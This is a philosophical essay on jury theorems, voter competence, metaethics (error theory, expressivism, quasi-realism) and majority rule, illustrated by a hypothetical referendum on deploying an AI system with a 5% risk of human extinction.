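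The philosopher Alvin Goldman arrived at a similar idea in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) by asking what voters need to know. As Baurmann and Brennan explain in *What Should the Voter Know?* (2009), Goldman wants each voter to ask which of two candidates would produce the better set of outcomes "from my point of view". Voters may care about other people's welfare as well as their own, so Ben's concern for future generations counts. If every voter knows the true answer, majority rule guarantees that most citizens get the outcomes they prefer, which Goldman considers a success for democracy.

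In *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth*, List and Spiekermann (2016) derive Goldman's thesis from a generalised jury theorem that replaces Condorcet's single truth with one truth for each voter. Condorcet's theorem is the special case in which the same option is correct for everyone.

Miller and Goldman could disagree about which option is correct for Ann. Goldman takes Ann's ranking of outcomes as given, so Ann can be wrong only about which outcomes her vote would help bring about. Miller asks what Ann would prefer with complete information, which might change what she wants as well as how she tries to get it. Suppose Ann has never thought about how many people could live after her, and would care about them if she did. Deployment may then be correct for her by Goldman's standard and incorrect by Miller's.

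### Why the larger side usually wins

Suppose that a share s of voters have values that favour option A, that the other voters' values favour option B, and that every voter has competence c. A gets votes from the people it suits who vote correctly, who make up sc of the electorate. It also gets votes from the people B suits who vote wrongly, who make up (1 − s)(1 − c). The expected vote for A is therefore

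sc + (1 − s)(1 − c) = 1/2 + 2(s − 1/2)(c − 1/2).

The right-hand side is above one half whenever s and c both are. If s and c are both 0.6, correct votes give A 36% of the total and mistaken votes give it another 16%, so it gets 52%. A large electorate is therefore almost certain to choose the option that suits most of its members, even though 40% of voters vote against their own values.

Mistakes on the two sides partly cancel out, which shrinks A's lead from 20 points to four. Miller calls this attenuation. Attenuation alone can't make A lose a large vote, but it makes the size of a majority hard to interpret. A result of 52% could mean that A suits 60% of voters and voters are right 60% of the time, that A suits 52.5% and they are right 90% of the time, or that A suits everyone and they are right only 52% of the time. In the second case about nine in ten of B's supporters voted correctly,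 while in the third all of them made a mistake.

### How a minority can win by making fewer mistakes

This calculation assumes that both sides are equally good at applying their own values. Suppose instead that the 60% of voters whose values favor A have a competence of 0.55, and the 40% whose values favor B have a competence of 0.8. A then gets 33% of all votes from its own side and 8% from mistakes on the other side. It loses with 41%, and a larger electorate would make its defeat more certain.

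Every voter in this example does better than a coin toss, and their average competence is 0.65, higher than before. If all voters shared one truth, the majority in a large group of independent voters with that average would almost certainly be right. When each voter has a truth of their own, a high average is not enough, because A can still lose if the voters for whom A is right make most of the mistakes.

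Miller gives the condition under which the larger side can expect to win. If A suits the majority, and the two sides have competences c(A) and c(B), both above one half, A's expected vote is above one half when

s/(1 − s) > (c(B) − 1/2)/(c(A) − 1/2).

A's expected vote is above one half only if A's side outnumbers B's by a greater ratio than B's side exceeds A's in competence, counting only competence above one half. Here A's side is 1.5 times as large, but B's side has six times as much competence above one half (0.3 against 0.05). The table shows A's expected vote for other combinations of competence when A suits 60% of voters.

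| Competence of the 60% | Other side at 0.55 | Other side at 0.6 | Other side at 0.7 | Other side at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 51% | 49% | 45% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 52% | 48% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 64% | 60% | 56% |

A barely competent majority can easily lose to a well-informed minority. If A suited 90% of voters but each of them had only a 55% chance of voting for it, and the other 10% never made a mistake, A would get only 49.5% of the vote. Miller concludes that unequal information is a greater danger to an electorate than low information.

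Miller looked for this effect in American National Election Study surveys from 1984 and 1988, in which people gave their own views on issues such as defence spending and said where they thought the presidential candidates stood. For each of 16 items, he simulated a referendum in which people voted for their own position. He then simulated an election in which they voted for the candidate they believed was closer to that position.

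The election reversed the referendum on four of the 16 items. On government aid to minorities in 1984, for example, the majority position fell from 54.3% in the referendum to 48.4% in the election, assuming that people who could not tell the candidates apart guessed at random. Attenuation alone would have left it at 51.8%, but people who held the minority position were also better at identifying the candidate who agreed with them. Their average income was lower than the majority's, so the better-informed side isn't always the richer one.

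The same respondents did better collectively when they all had the same question to answer. On average, only about half of them correctly identified which candidate or party was closer to a given position, but correct answers outnumbered incorrect ones on all 16 items. (Most of the others gave no answer or saw no difference.)

In all four reversals, the majority position had less than 55% support in the referendum. This suggests that many voters can make mistakes without reversing a large majority, but Miller's test was fairly easy. He treated people's stated positions as their true preferences, though he acknowledged that some might have changed their minds with more information. His voters only had to match a candidate to a position they already held. In a vote on AI, voters would also have to work out which position follows from their values.

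### Which side would misapply its values in a vote on AI?

Suppose again that 60% of voters share Ann's values, that 40% share Ben's, and that everyone knows the risk of extinction is 5%. If nobody made a mistake, deployment would win with 60% of the vote. If Ann's side had a competence of 0.55 and Ben's had 0.8, holding back would win with 59%. If the competences were swapped, deployment would win with 66%, more than the share of voters it suits. Nobody has measured how competent either side is, but we can ask which has the harder task.

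Ann's side has less room for error than Ben's, because her expected gain from deployment is nearly five times her expected loss, whereas his expected loss is about 21 times his expected gain. He could miscalculate badly and still vote correctly. Ann also has to accept a one in twenty chance that everyone dies, including her. Some people might agree with every step of her calculation and still refuse to act on it.

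A voter who refuses might care about avoiding catastrophe for its own sake, in which case refusing could be correct for her. But if we explain every surprising vote by adding another value, nobody can ever vote against their own values, and competence is always 1. We need evidence of people's values other than their votes, such as what they say after a careful explanation of the choice.

Ben's side may be more likely to forget the consideration that should decide its vote. A reminder about the long term changed many answers in the experiment by Schubert and colleagues. Voter-specific competence depends on what the participants themselves cared about, not on how bad extinction really is. If the reminder brought out a concern for future generations that they already had, many people on Ben's side would probably misapply their own values unless reminded. If it gave them a new concern, the changed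 answers are not evidence of an earlier mistake by Goldman's standard.

Miller notes that a minority with intense views may be better informed than a more apathetic majority. People who devote themselves to reducing existential risk have presumably thought harder about extinction than most voters. But if Ben's side made up 40% of a national electorate, a few such people would hardly raise its average competence.

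Research on other votes is of limited help. Ahissar, in *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, cites several writers who argue that voters often fail to serve their own interests. One of them, the philosopher Jason Brennan, points out that economists widely expected leaving the European Union to harm the British people who voted for it. Voting to leave would be a mistake if those voters cared most about their incomes. But some may have voted correctly because they were willing to accept lower incomes in exchange for more national control over laws or immigration.

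Voters may also be unable to predict how they will judge an outcome once they live with it. Baurmann and Brennan raise this problem for Goldman, because people's priorities depend on circumstances that can change during a government's term. Ann may expect to be glad of ten extra years and then find them empty. Her later regret does not make her vote wrong if her present values determine which option is correct for her. But if her later values determine it, she may have no fixed answer to find, because living with advanced AI could change what she values.

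### What should the losing side conclude?

If votes are independent, the electorate is large, and the two sides' competences meet Miller's condition, the winning option is probably the one that most voters' values favour when correctly applied. Those who lost may also have voted correctly by their own values, whereas in Condorcet's original setting, anyone who votes against the correct option is wrong.

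A losing voter who is unsure what his own values imply may still have some reason to reconsider. Suppose Carl voted for B and knows that everyone's competence is 0.6. If 52% of a large electorate votes for A, he can infer that A suits about 60% of voters. If he has no idea whether his values are typical, the odds that A suits him are 60 to 40 before he considers his own judgment. He judged that B suits him, and he is right 60% of the time, so he should multiply those odds by 40/60. That makes them even, so Carl should now be undecided.

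In general, Carl should switch to A only if s is greater than c, that is, if he is more likely to have typical values than to have voted correctly. If all voters shared a single truth, s would be 1, and a large vote should persuade any voter who was less than certain. Ben has no such reason to reconsider. He knows that he counts future generations and that most voters do not, so he learns nothing about what his own values favour from how people like Ann voted.

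### Correct for which electorate?

List and Spiekermann argue that Goldman's picture still allows for an overall truth about the correct outcome for the electorate, but only one derived from the truths for the individual voters. This overall truth may therefore change if the electorate changes. For a fixed electorate, the voters' values can settle it before anyone votes.

Suppose that deployment suits 60% of the one million voters in one country and 30% of the two million voters in a neighbouring country. If the first country votes alone, deployment is correct for its electorate. If the two countries vote together, deployment suits 1.2 million of the three million voters, so holding back is correct, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

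Jury theorems usually favour adding voters, but if each voter has a truth of their own, this is safe only when the new voters come from the population whose majority we want to identify. Two million voters from the neighbouring country would make a vote less likely to identify what suits the first country. They could still have a good claim to take part, since extinction would kill them too, but we can't use the theorem to decide whether they should.

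Choosing voters for their expertise can also change the answer. Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which only sufficiently competent people may vote. Van der Haak, in *The Incompatibility of Moral Relativism and Brennan's Argument for Epistocracy*, objects that epistocracy could fail if moral facts depend on the values of a society's majority, because experts may not share those values. Suppose deployment suits 60% of the public but only 40% of the experts, and that experts apply their own values correctly 95% of the time, while the public does so 60% of the time. The expected vote for deployment is then 41% among experts and 52% among the public. A large panel of experts would almost certainly choose the option that suits fewer members of the public, because the experts reliably apply their own values.

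The experts could try to vote by the public's values instead, if they knew what those were. Van der Haak draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's proposal that citizens choose society's aims and legislators choose the means, as a boat's owner tells the captain where to go. Voters could then say how much future people should count and leave the calculation to others. This would remove voters' arithmetic mistakes, but they could still forget something they care about. Brennan also objects that citizens would still need some competence to apply their values to concrete issues.

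Ahissar finds a related difference between direct votes and votes by elected representatives. When everyone shares the same truth, voters with little competence often do better by electing someone to decide for them. When each voter has their own truth, a direct vote tends to do better even if voters are only slightly better than random, although in some cases representatives remain the better choice however competent the voters are. Delegation might help less in a vote on AI because a representative who is excellent at applying Ann's values will usually choose wrongly for Ben.

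### Should a relativist want more than this?

A moral realist and an error theorist could agree that most voters' values favour deployment, because that is a fact about the voters. Subjectivists, for whom moral claims are true relative to each person's own attitudes, can add that deployment is right relative to Ann, who favours it, and wrong relative to Ben, who opposes it. But they could have said that before the vote. They learn from the result roughly how many people share Ann's attitude, and that doesn't yet give anyone a reason to deploy.

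A relativist who wants to say that Ben is mistaken could adopt James Ryan's societal relativism, which van der Haak describes. On this view, the majority's preference in a society is the basis of facts about right and wrong there. This is a kind of moral majoritarianism and goes well beyond the theorem. A subjectivist who adopted it would have to give up the idea that Ben's own values determine what is right for him.

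Subjectivists could instead keep a separate truth for each voter and add the principle that a community should do what suits most of its members. On their view, this principle is true only for people who accept it. If Ben accepts it, he can think that holding back was the better option and still think he should let deployment go ahead because he lost the vote. If he rejects it, being outnumbered gives him no reason to give way.

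Even someone who wants to satisfy as many people's values as possible might object that defining the overall truth as what suits the majority ignores how much is at stake for each person. If A gives 51 people one extra day of life and kills the other 49, A is correct for the majority and therefore, by that definition, correct overall. When people vote on their own interests, we might deal with this by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Adding them up is much harder when people vote on their moral values. Ann and Ben both measure the stakes in years of life, but most of the years Ben counts belong to future people whom Ann doesn't count. To calculate a total, we would first have to decide whether those years count, which is what Ann and Ben disagree about.

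## Can someone who denies moral facts still say that the majority is probably right?

Suppose that 101 voters agree that the risk of extinction is 5%, so they disagree only about values. 61 of them vote to hold the AI system back, and a newspaper concludes, "60% voted to hold the system back, so holding back is probably right." A realist or a constructivist can accept this conclusion if the voters are competent. Many philosophers deny that there are moral facts for voters to be competent about, so they have to reject the conclusion or explain what else it could mean.

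### Do political questions have right answers?

Some critics of epistemic democracy reject the newspaper's reasoning without relying on a theory of morality. Schwartzberg argues that even a sympathetic reader might think few of the questions facing a democracy can have true answers. She cites the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson, who hold that most political disputes involve no "fact of the matter waiting to be discovered". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Russell Muirhead's criticism of Landemore as an example of the same complaint. Muirhead thinks that politics is often about what should count as a problem, and that this question has no single right answer.

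Schwartzberg uses welfare policy to illustrate the difficulty. Voters can try to predict which of two bills would reduce poverty more, or which would reduce fraud more. But they also have to decide which of these goals a welfare bill should pursue, and that isn't a prediction. The vote on AI likewise combines a prediction, the 5% risk, with a decision about how much weight to give future people.

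Schwartzberg calls an independent standard of correctness "implausible and unachievable", and these are two different objections. The standard is implausible if nothing makes one option right, and unachievable if something does but nobody can tell whether a decision meets it. A realist could accept the second objection. Schwartzberg also points out that reasonable citizens disagree about justice, but people can disagree about a question that has an answer.

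The critics also say only that most political questions lack true answers, so they need a reason to count the vote on AI among them. Schwartzberg discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that people's preferences should settle where to build a ballpark but that questions about rights have correct answers. A decision that might kill everyone, including people who voted against it, seems more like a question about rights than a question about where to build a ballpark.

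Replacing "right" with a weaker word doesn't help. A contributor to *Epistemic Democracy and Its Critics* notes that some defenders of epistemic democracy find talk of truth too strong and claim only that democracy produces better decisions. But if nothing makes holding back right, nothing makes it better either, unless "better" means better at achieving something people already want.

*Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016), a reply to Muirhead, argues that fair procedures alone can't make a democracy legitimate, so its legitimacy must rest partly on its ability to make good decisions. Even if democracies do need right answers to be legitimate, it doesn't follow that right answers exist. Someone who denies moral facts could accept the argument and conclude that no democracy is legitimate.

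### Error theory

An error theorist agrees with the critics about every moral question, so a voter's competence in a moral vote is undefined. We could instead define competence as the probability of choosing a morally right option, but that probability would be zero for every voter, and adding voters would not raise it.

An error theorist thinks it is untrue that deploying the system is wrong, so if the ballot asked, "Is it wrong to deploy the system?", those who voted "no" would appear to be correct. But the error theorist would say the same about "Is it wrong to hold the system back?" A perfectly competent electorate would answer "no" to both questions and be no closer to a decision. These answers would also mislead anyone who took "not wrong" to mean "morally permissible", since an error theorist need not accept that either option is permissible.

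An error theorist can still treat the vote as evidence of what people want. It could also be evidence about which option serves a particular goal, such as avoiding extinction, if voters were answering that question. None of this makes holding back morally right, so an error theorist has to reject the newspaper's conclusion.

But few people are certain that error theory is true. Suppose a voter, Dora, thinks there is a 20% chance that neither option is right, a 40% chance that holding back is right, and a 40% chance that deploying is right. She believes that if there is a right answer, the majority will almost certainly choose it, and that if there isn't, the vote is equally likely to go either way.

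When holding back wins, Dora can rule out nearly all of the 40% she gave to deployment. She can also rule out half of the 20% she gave to error theory, the half in which there is no right answer and deployment wins. That leaves 40 points for holding back and 10 for error theory, so she should now be 80% confident that holding back is right. If she had started out 60% confident in error theory, with the rest split equally, she would end up only 40% confident that holding back is right. The vote would have doubled her confidence from 20%, but she still couldn't say that the majority was probably right.

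In both cases, the vote doesn't change her confidence in error theory. To learn from the vote whether moral facts exist, she would need some reason to expect different results if they existed.

### Simple expressivism

Early expressivists denied moral facts as bluntly as error theorists. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, quotes Ayer's claim that in calling an action right or wrong, "I am not making any factual statement". On this view, the 61 voters expressed approval of holding back and the other 40 expressed approval of deployment. The result measures their attitudes, and if the voters are a random sample of the country, it is also evidence of the country's attitudes.

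A simple expressivist can therefore accept that 60% voted to hold the system back, but has trouble with "so holding back is probably right". If calling something right amounts to cheering for it, it is unclear what "probably" adds. The newspaper might be cheering half-heartedly, but that differs from claiming that something is likely.

Blackburn raises a more general problem in an interview, *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* (2002). Emotivists, the early expressivists, explained "It's good to be kind to your mother" as something like "Hurray to be kind to your mother". But people also say that if kindness to your mother is good, so is kindness to your father. Someone who says this is not cheering for anyone's kindness, and "if hurray to be kind to your mother" doesn't make sense. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem.

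The same problem affects the premises of a jury theorem. Calling voters competent means that they will probably vote for holding back if it is right, and for deployment if that is right. A simple expressivist can't explain what these "if" clauses mean, and so can't ask whether voters' competence exceeds one half.

The result of the vote could still matter to a simple expressivist. If Dora approves of doing whatever most of her fellow citizens approve of, she would support holding back because it had won, without treating the vote as evidence that it was right.

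### How quasi-realists recover truth and error

Quasi-realists have more options because they can use the thin notion of truth. In this sense, anyone willing to say that deployment is wrong can also say "It is true that deployment is wrong", which adds nothing except perhaps emphasis.

Ridge (2015) explains in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that realists usually begin with an account of moral facts and treat moral judgments as representing them, while quasi-realists begin with the psychology of moral judgment, including its desire-like role in guiding action. Quasi-realists then try to justify using realist-sounding language, including talk of moral truth. Once they can call moral claims true, they can also speak of moral belief, since believing something is taking it to be true.

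Quasi-realists can also say that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. They treat "Deployment would be wrong even if everyone voted for it" as an ordinary moral judgment about that situation rather than a claim about the nature of morality, so they can sincerely make it. If Dora makes that judgment, she denies that winning a vote makes an option right. Jury theorems require a standard of rightness that is independent of the vote in this way.

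Voters also have to be able to get the answer wrong. In a passage that Ridge quotes, Blackburn explains how he can worry about being morally mistaken. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that people form bad opinions when they lack these qualities, and thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. For him, worrying that he is mistaken about something means worrying that he might change his mind if he improved in these respects.

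Allan Gibbard, another leading expressivist, treats moral judgments as more like plans, and plans can also allow for error. Dora might plan never to trust what she decides when she is frightened. If she then votes in a panic, she can think her vote was a mistake by her own standards.

A quasi-realist can therefore say that well-informed, imaginative people are more likely to be right about extinction, that these 101 voters are such people, and that holding back is probably right. These claims sound just like a realist's. To be entitled to them, a quasi-realist needs to explain why we should expect the votes to match the moral truth and what it means for a moral judgment to be probable.

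### Why would votes match the moral truth?

Golub (2017), in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, discusses a challenge usually put to realists, which is to explain how people's beliefs about objective moral facts came to be mostly true. Realists may assume that there are such facts and that people are reliable about them, without having to prove that reliability. Their explanation may also use any moral claims they accept.

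Golub argues that quasi-realists face the challenge too, and can't escape it just by pointing out that moral judgments are like desires. If Dora thinks that future people matter whatever anyone feels about them, she should be able to say why 61 people's feelings are a guide to how much future people matter.

Dora can treat the majority's vote as evidence of what is right without saying that moral facts cause people's votes. A falling barometer is evidence of rain even though neither causes the other, because low air pressure leads to both. Similarly, Dora might say that the voters chose to hold the system back because they thought about everything humanity would lose, and that this same loss makes deployment wrong. The first claim is psychological and the second is a moral judgment, and together they explain why the votes match the moral truth.

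But calling these voters reliable is then partly a moral judgment, and Ann doesn't share it. She thinks the loss of people who would never exist should not count, and that voters moved by it are responding to the wrong thing. She might expect them to be wrong about extinction more often than right. The table assumes that votes are independent and shows how the same result affects the odds that holding back is right, depending on how competent one thinks each voter is.

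| Competence attributed to each voter | Effect of a 61 to 40 vote on the odds that holding back is right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | Multiplied by about 5,000 |
| 0.55 | Multiplied by about 68 |
| 0.50 | No change |
| 0.45 | Divided by about 68 |
| 0.40 | Divided by about 5,000 |

If Dora thinks the voters' competence is 0.6 and Ann thinks it is 0.4, the result should make Dora almost certain that holding back is right and make Ann even more confident that it is wrong. Both are applying the theorem correctly, but Dora cannot use it to change Ann's mind, because it gives Ann no reason to accept Dora's figure.

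This seriously limits what a quasi-realist can get from a vote, but a realist faces much the same limit. Realists can add that, as a matter of objective fact, either Ann or Dora has misjudged the voters, but that doesn't help Ann find out which of them has. A quasi-realist Dora can also sincerely say that Ann has misjudged the voters.

People who disagree about extinction may still agree about what makes someone a good judge of it. Suppose Ann says before the vote that she would trust people who had spent a week on the question and could explain the best arguments on both sides. Researchers could check whether the 101 voters fit this description without deciding whether future people count. If the voters did, and Ann accepts that such people have a competence of 0.55, the result gives her a reason to doubt her own view. If her odds in favour of deployment were 100 to one before the vote,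 they should be about three to two after it.

Ann might respond to the result by deciding that the voters were not good judges. This can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to suspect a bathroom scale that reads 300 kilograms when you step on it. But if Ann trusts only those who agree with her, no vote could teach her anything. To learn from a vote, she needs to be at least as sure of her description of a good judge as she is of her view about future people, and it is easy to imagine someone being surer of the description.

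Schwartzberg hopes to keep this interest in good judgment without the standard of correctness. Her alternative to epistemic democracy, "judgment democracy", includes institutions that help citizens form "high-quality judgments". She leaves open whether these judgments are about the voter's own interests or the common good. But it is hard to see what makes a moral judgment high-quality if it is no more likely than any other to be right. A quasi-realist who admires careful reflection would normally expect it to lead to fewer moral mistakes, and that expectation brings back a standard of correctness, if only a thin one.

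### What does "probably" mean to an expressivist?

The newspaper says that holding back is *probably* right. For a cognitivist, moral confidence works like any other confidence, so Dora can be 80% sure that holding back is right just as she can be 80% sure that it will rain. Expressivists have to find some feature of an attitude that could serve as the 80%.

The strength of the attitude is the natural candidate for certainty. But Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that moral judgments vary in two ways. Bykvist and Olson (2012) explain in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* that people can be more or less certain that something is wrong, and can also think it more or less seriously wrong. Dora may be certain that telling a small lie is a minor wrong, and very unsure whether deployment is a terrible one. If the strength of her attitude represents how certain she is, no feature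 of the attitude is left to represent how serious she thinks each wrong is.

An expressivist could try to measure certainty by how well an attitude would survive new information and further reflection. In *Metaethical Implications*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this confuses certainty with robustness. Someone who keeps changing sides may feel completely certain each time.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, answers Smith by dividing a moral judgment into an attitude and the blame it is directed at. He borrows the idea from Mark Schroeder, who treats the judgment that murder is wrong as an attitude of "being for" blaming people for murder. In Sepielli's version, the strength of the attitude represents how certain someone is, and the strength of the blame represents how serious they think the wrong is. Bykvist and Olson give the example of a person who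 is strongly for weakly blaming people who don't pay their taxes, which means the person is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong. If Dora is weakly for strongly blaming people who deploy the system, she thinks deployment might be a terrible wrong but isn't confident that it is.

Schroeder developed this structure to deal with the Frege-Geach problem, particularly for the word "not". Being for blaming someone clearly conflicts with being for *not* blaming them, just as "wrong" conflicts with "not wrong". Sepielli argues that any expressivist theory with a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem can also meet Smith's challenge. That would help a defender of jury theorems, who needs both "if" and "probably".

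Probabilities also need a maximum. If Dora is 80% sure that deployment is wrong, she should be 20% sure that it is not, because she is 100% sure that it is one or the other. Desires have no obvious maximum, since however much you want something, you could want it more. Sepielli sets the maximum by saying that everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming", just as everyone should be fully certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong.

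Bykvist and Olson find this absurd. Unless Dora is certain that deployment is wrong, she has to be more for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. They compare this to being more in favour of "being happy or not being happy" than of being happy. Sepielli could reply that being for something is not the same as wanting it. But Schroeder describes being for something as a motivating state like desire, and if it isn't one, the theory loses much of what made it expressivist.

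Bykvist and Olson also object that a person who becomes depressed may be less strongly for praising charity without becoming any less sure that charity is good. They add that if a demon threatened to torture your family unless you were for praising some practice, you would have an excellent reason to be for praising it but no evidence that it was right.

They also doubt that Sepielli can compare moral certainty with ordinary certainty. Dora may be surer that the risk is 5% than that future people count, but if the first is a belief and the second is a kind of desire, it is unclear what makes one stronger than the other. This matters for voting because the probability that holding back is right usually depends on both kinds of certainty.

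Schroeder has suggested making the comparison by treating ordinary beliefs as a kind of being for too. Believing that 2 + 2 = 4 would then consist in being for proceeding as if 2 + 2 = 4. Bykvist and Olson reply that the problems raised by depression and demons would then extend to all beliefs, including arithmetical ones. Expressivists would also lose the contrast between beliefs and desires that first attracted many of them to the view.

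Other proposals have not ended the dispute. Bykvist and Olson (2009), in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude*, had already criticised replies to Smith from James Lenman and Michael Ridge, and Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, rejected two more from John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder. Björkholm, Bykvist and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, report that all these attempts have been "found wanting", but they cite only Bykvist and Olson's own papers for that verdict. The 2020 paper also discusses a newer proposal from Ridge, who thinks quasi-realists can explain certainty as realists do, roughly by what people would be willing to bet.

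People are surer of some moral claims than of others. If expressivists can't explain this, they have a problem with moral judgment in general, whether or not anyone votes. Until they can, a quasi-realist who says the majority is "probably right" is relying on an explanation that quasi-realists need anyway.

### Could Ann be wrong about what matters most to her?

To learn from losing a vote, Ann must be able to think that she might be wrong. On Blackburn's account, this means thinking that she might change her mind if she became better informed, more imaginative or otherwise improved. In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan accepts that this account covers many ordinary doubts but argues that it fails for the most basic moral beliefs.

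Egan calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead them to give it up. Ridge points out that this definition could mean several things when people change gradually, since their idea of an improvement may change too. He settles on the reading in which each change must count as an improvement by the standards the person has at that moment. If Ann's belief that only living people count is stable in this sense, she has no rational way to abandon it.

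Suppose Ann thinks that her belief is stable, meaning that no improvement would change her mind. On Blackburn's account, she then can't coherently think that it might be mistaken, because that would mean thinking that some improvement might change her mind. Yet she can think that Ben's belief is stable and mistaken, since she doesn't share his starting point. Ann therefore seems to have a guarantee against fundamental error that she denies to everyone else, which is the smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid. No vote could lower her confidence either, because if she gives zero probability to being wrong, multiplying it by 5,000 still gives zero.

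Blackburn replies that Egan confuses changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer would *regard* as improvements. Ann's belief might survive every change she would regard as an improvement, yet not survive a change that actually is one. Ridge agrees that Egan confuses the two, but thinks Blackburn still needs to explain what someone is thinking when they think "I might be fundamentally mistaken".

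On Ridge's own account, to say that something might be so is, roughly, to say that any acceptable standard for weighing the evidence would permit us to believe it. So Ann can think that her evidence permits the belief that future people count, and also think that no improvement would lead her to believe this. Ridge thinks that Egan's argument depends on confusing what Ann *could* reasonably believe with what she *would* come to believe.

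If Ridge is right, a quasi-realist can admit the possibility of fundamental error and so can learn from a majority. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) instead argues that we can ease Egan's worry by treating smugness as a vice. We ordinarily call people smug when they won't listen, whatever they think about the nature of moral judgment. Ann could avoid smugness by taking the 61 votes as a reason to think again. But that would show only that she is open-minded, and the vote can't change her odds unless she already gives some chance to being wrong.

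Egan's problem arises only if Ann is certain that her belief is stable. People's views about extinction often aren't stable. Schubert and colleagues found that a short reminder about the long term changed many participants' answers. If Ann isn't sure that her view would survive more information and reflection, she can doubt it on Blackburn's original account. If 61 thoughtful people have considered the same question and disagreed with her, that is some evidence that her view would not survive.

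### Has the quasi-realist become a realist?

If quasi-realists can speak of moral truth, moral error and competent voters, it is hard to say what they still deny. James Dreier called this problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004. Once "true" adds almost nothing to a moral judgment, words such as "fact" and "belief" can be interpreted just as minimally, until a quasi-realist can accept every sentence that a realist accepts. Someone might then argue that a quasi-realist who applies a jury theorem to morality has become a realist.

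According to Golub's *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, Dreier thinks realists and expressivists still differ. They may agree on every moral claim, and even on which claims are true, but they explain the meaning of moral words differently. Realists appeal to moral facts, or to a relation between moral words and the world, while expressivists appeal to the attitudes of the people who use the words.

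This difference does not affect the arithmetic. The theorem uses the probability that a voter chooses the right option, and Dora can put that at 0.6 whether she explains the word "right" by moral facts or by attitudes. If Dreier is correct, she can therefore apply a jury theorem to a moral vote without being a realist. Golub argues in *Expressivism and realist explanations* that even the explanations need not conflict, because quasi-realists can interpret realists' explanations in the same thin way. If so, it is harder to say what Dora would add to her view by calling herself a realist.

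A robust realist might try to explain the voters' reliability without relying on a contested moral judgment, by saying that voters detect the wrongness of deployment much as a thermometer detects heat. But wrongness would then have to affect people's minds, and many robust realists deny that it does. Those realists have to explain the match between votes and moral truth as Dora did, by finding something that both influences voters and matters morally. Ann can then reject their explanation for the same reason she rejected Dora's.

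## What can a majority settle if it tracks no truth?

Ann and Ben may never agree about future people, and perhaps neither of them is right. Their country still has to deploy the AI system or hold it back. If 60% of voters choose deployment, Ben may think he should accept the result because the vote was fair, even if it gives him no evidence that deployment is right. This is the procedural claim, and several defences of it don't assume that the moral question has a correct answer.

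### What is special about majority rule?

A group could let its oldest member decide, require a two-thirds majority, or give some people more votes than others. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names them as follows:

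1. Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
2. Anonymity: the result depends on how many people vote each way, whoever they are.
3. Neutrality: the rule favours neither option, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
4. Positive responsiveness: if some voters switch to an option and nobody else changes, the result can't move away from that option, and if there was a tie, that option now wins.

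Suppose 100 people vote and split 50 to 50 between deployment and holding back. If they all switch sides, the split is still 50 to 50, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same, but neutrality requires it to reverse. Only a tie satisfies both. If one voter then switches to deployment, the count is 51 to 49, and positive responsiveness makes deployment win. It also wins with any larger majority. The same reasoning applies to holding back, and a similar argument covers odd numbers of voters.

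None of the conditions refers to a correct option. But May showed only that anyone who accepts all four must accept majority rule, and Ann and Ben might disagree about neutrality. Requiring a two-thirds majority for deployment would violate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that may be justifiable when there is a presumption in favour of one option, like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Ben could argue for a similar presumption against risking extinction. Ann could reply that people who will die waiting for a cure deserve as much protection. If voters split 60 to 40 in favour of deployment, it wins under majority rule and loses under the two-thirds rule. Ann and Ben therefore can't choose between the rules without judging which outcome would be worse to impose on people who don't want it.

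### How often do people get their way?

Another argument for majority rule is that it gives people what they voted for as often as possible. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), Douglas Rae compared the voting rules a committee could adopt, from letting any single member impose a policy to requiring everyone to agree. He took the position of a member who doesn't know what she will want in future and assumes that each member is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that if members vote independently, majority rule gives her the smallest chance of being on the losing side.

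In a committee of five, a member gets her way under majority rule if at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens in 11 of the 16 ways they could vote. The table compares this with other ways of deciding.

| How the committee of five decides | Chance that a member gets her way |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| All five must agree to a change | 53% |
| One member, drawn by lot, decides | 60% |
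| Four must agree to a change | 63% |
| Majority | 69% |

The advantage nearly disappears in a large electorate if every vote is like a coin toss. With a million voters, each would get her way about 50.04% of the time. Opinion is usually more lopsided, which makes the advantage larger. If 60% of voters favour deployment, majority rule satisfies that 60%, while the opposite result would satisfy 40%. A voter picked at random has the best chance of getting her way under majority rule, however people came to their opinions.

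Ben already knows he is on the smaller side, so he isn't a voter picked at random. The Rae–Taylor argument could give him a reason to accept majority rule for a long series of votes on topics he can't foresee, since he would expect to win more than half of them. It gives him much less reason to accept a single majority vote on extinction. The argument is also weaker when people's preferences are correlated. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that in some such cases another rule gives every member better prospects.

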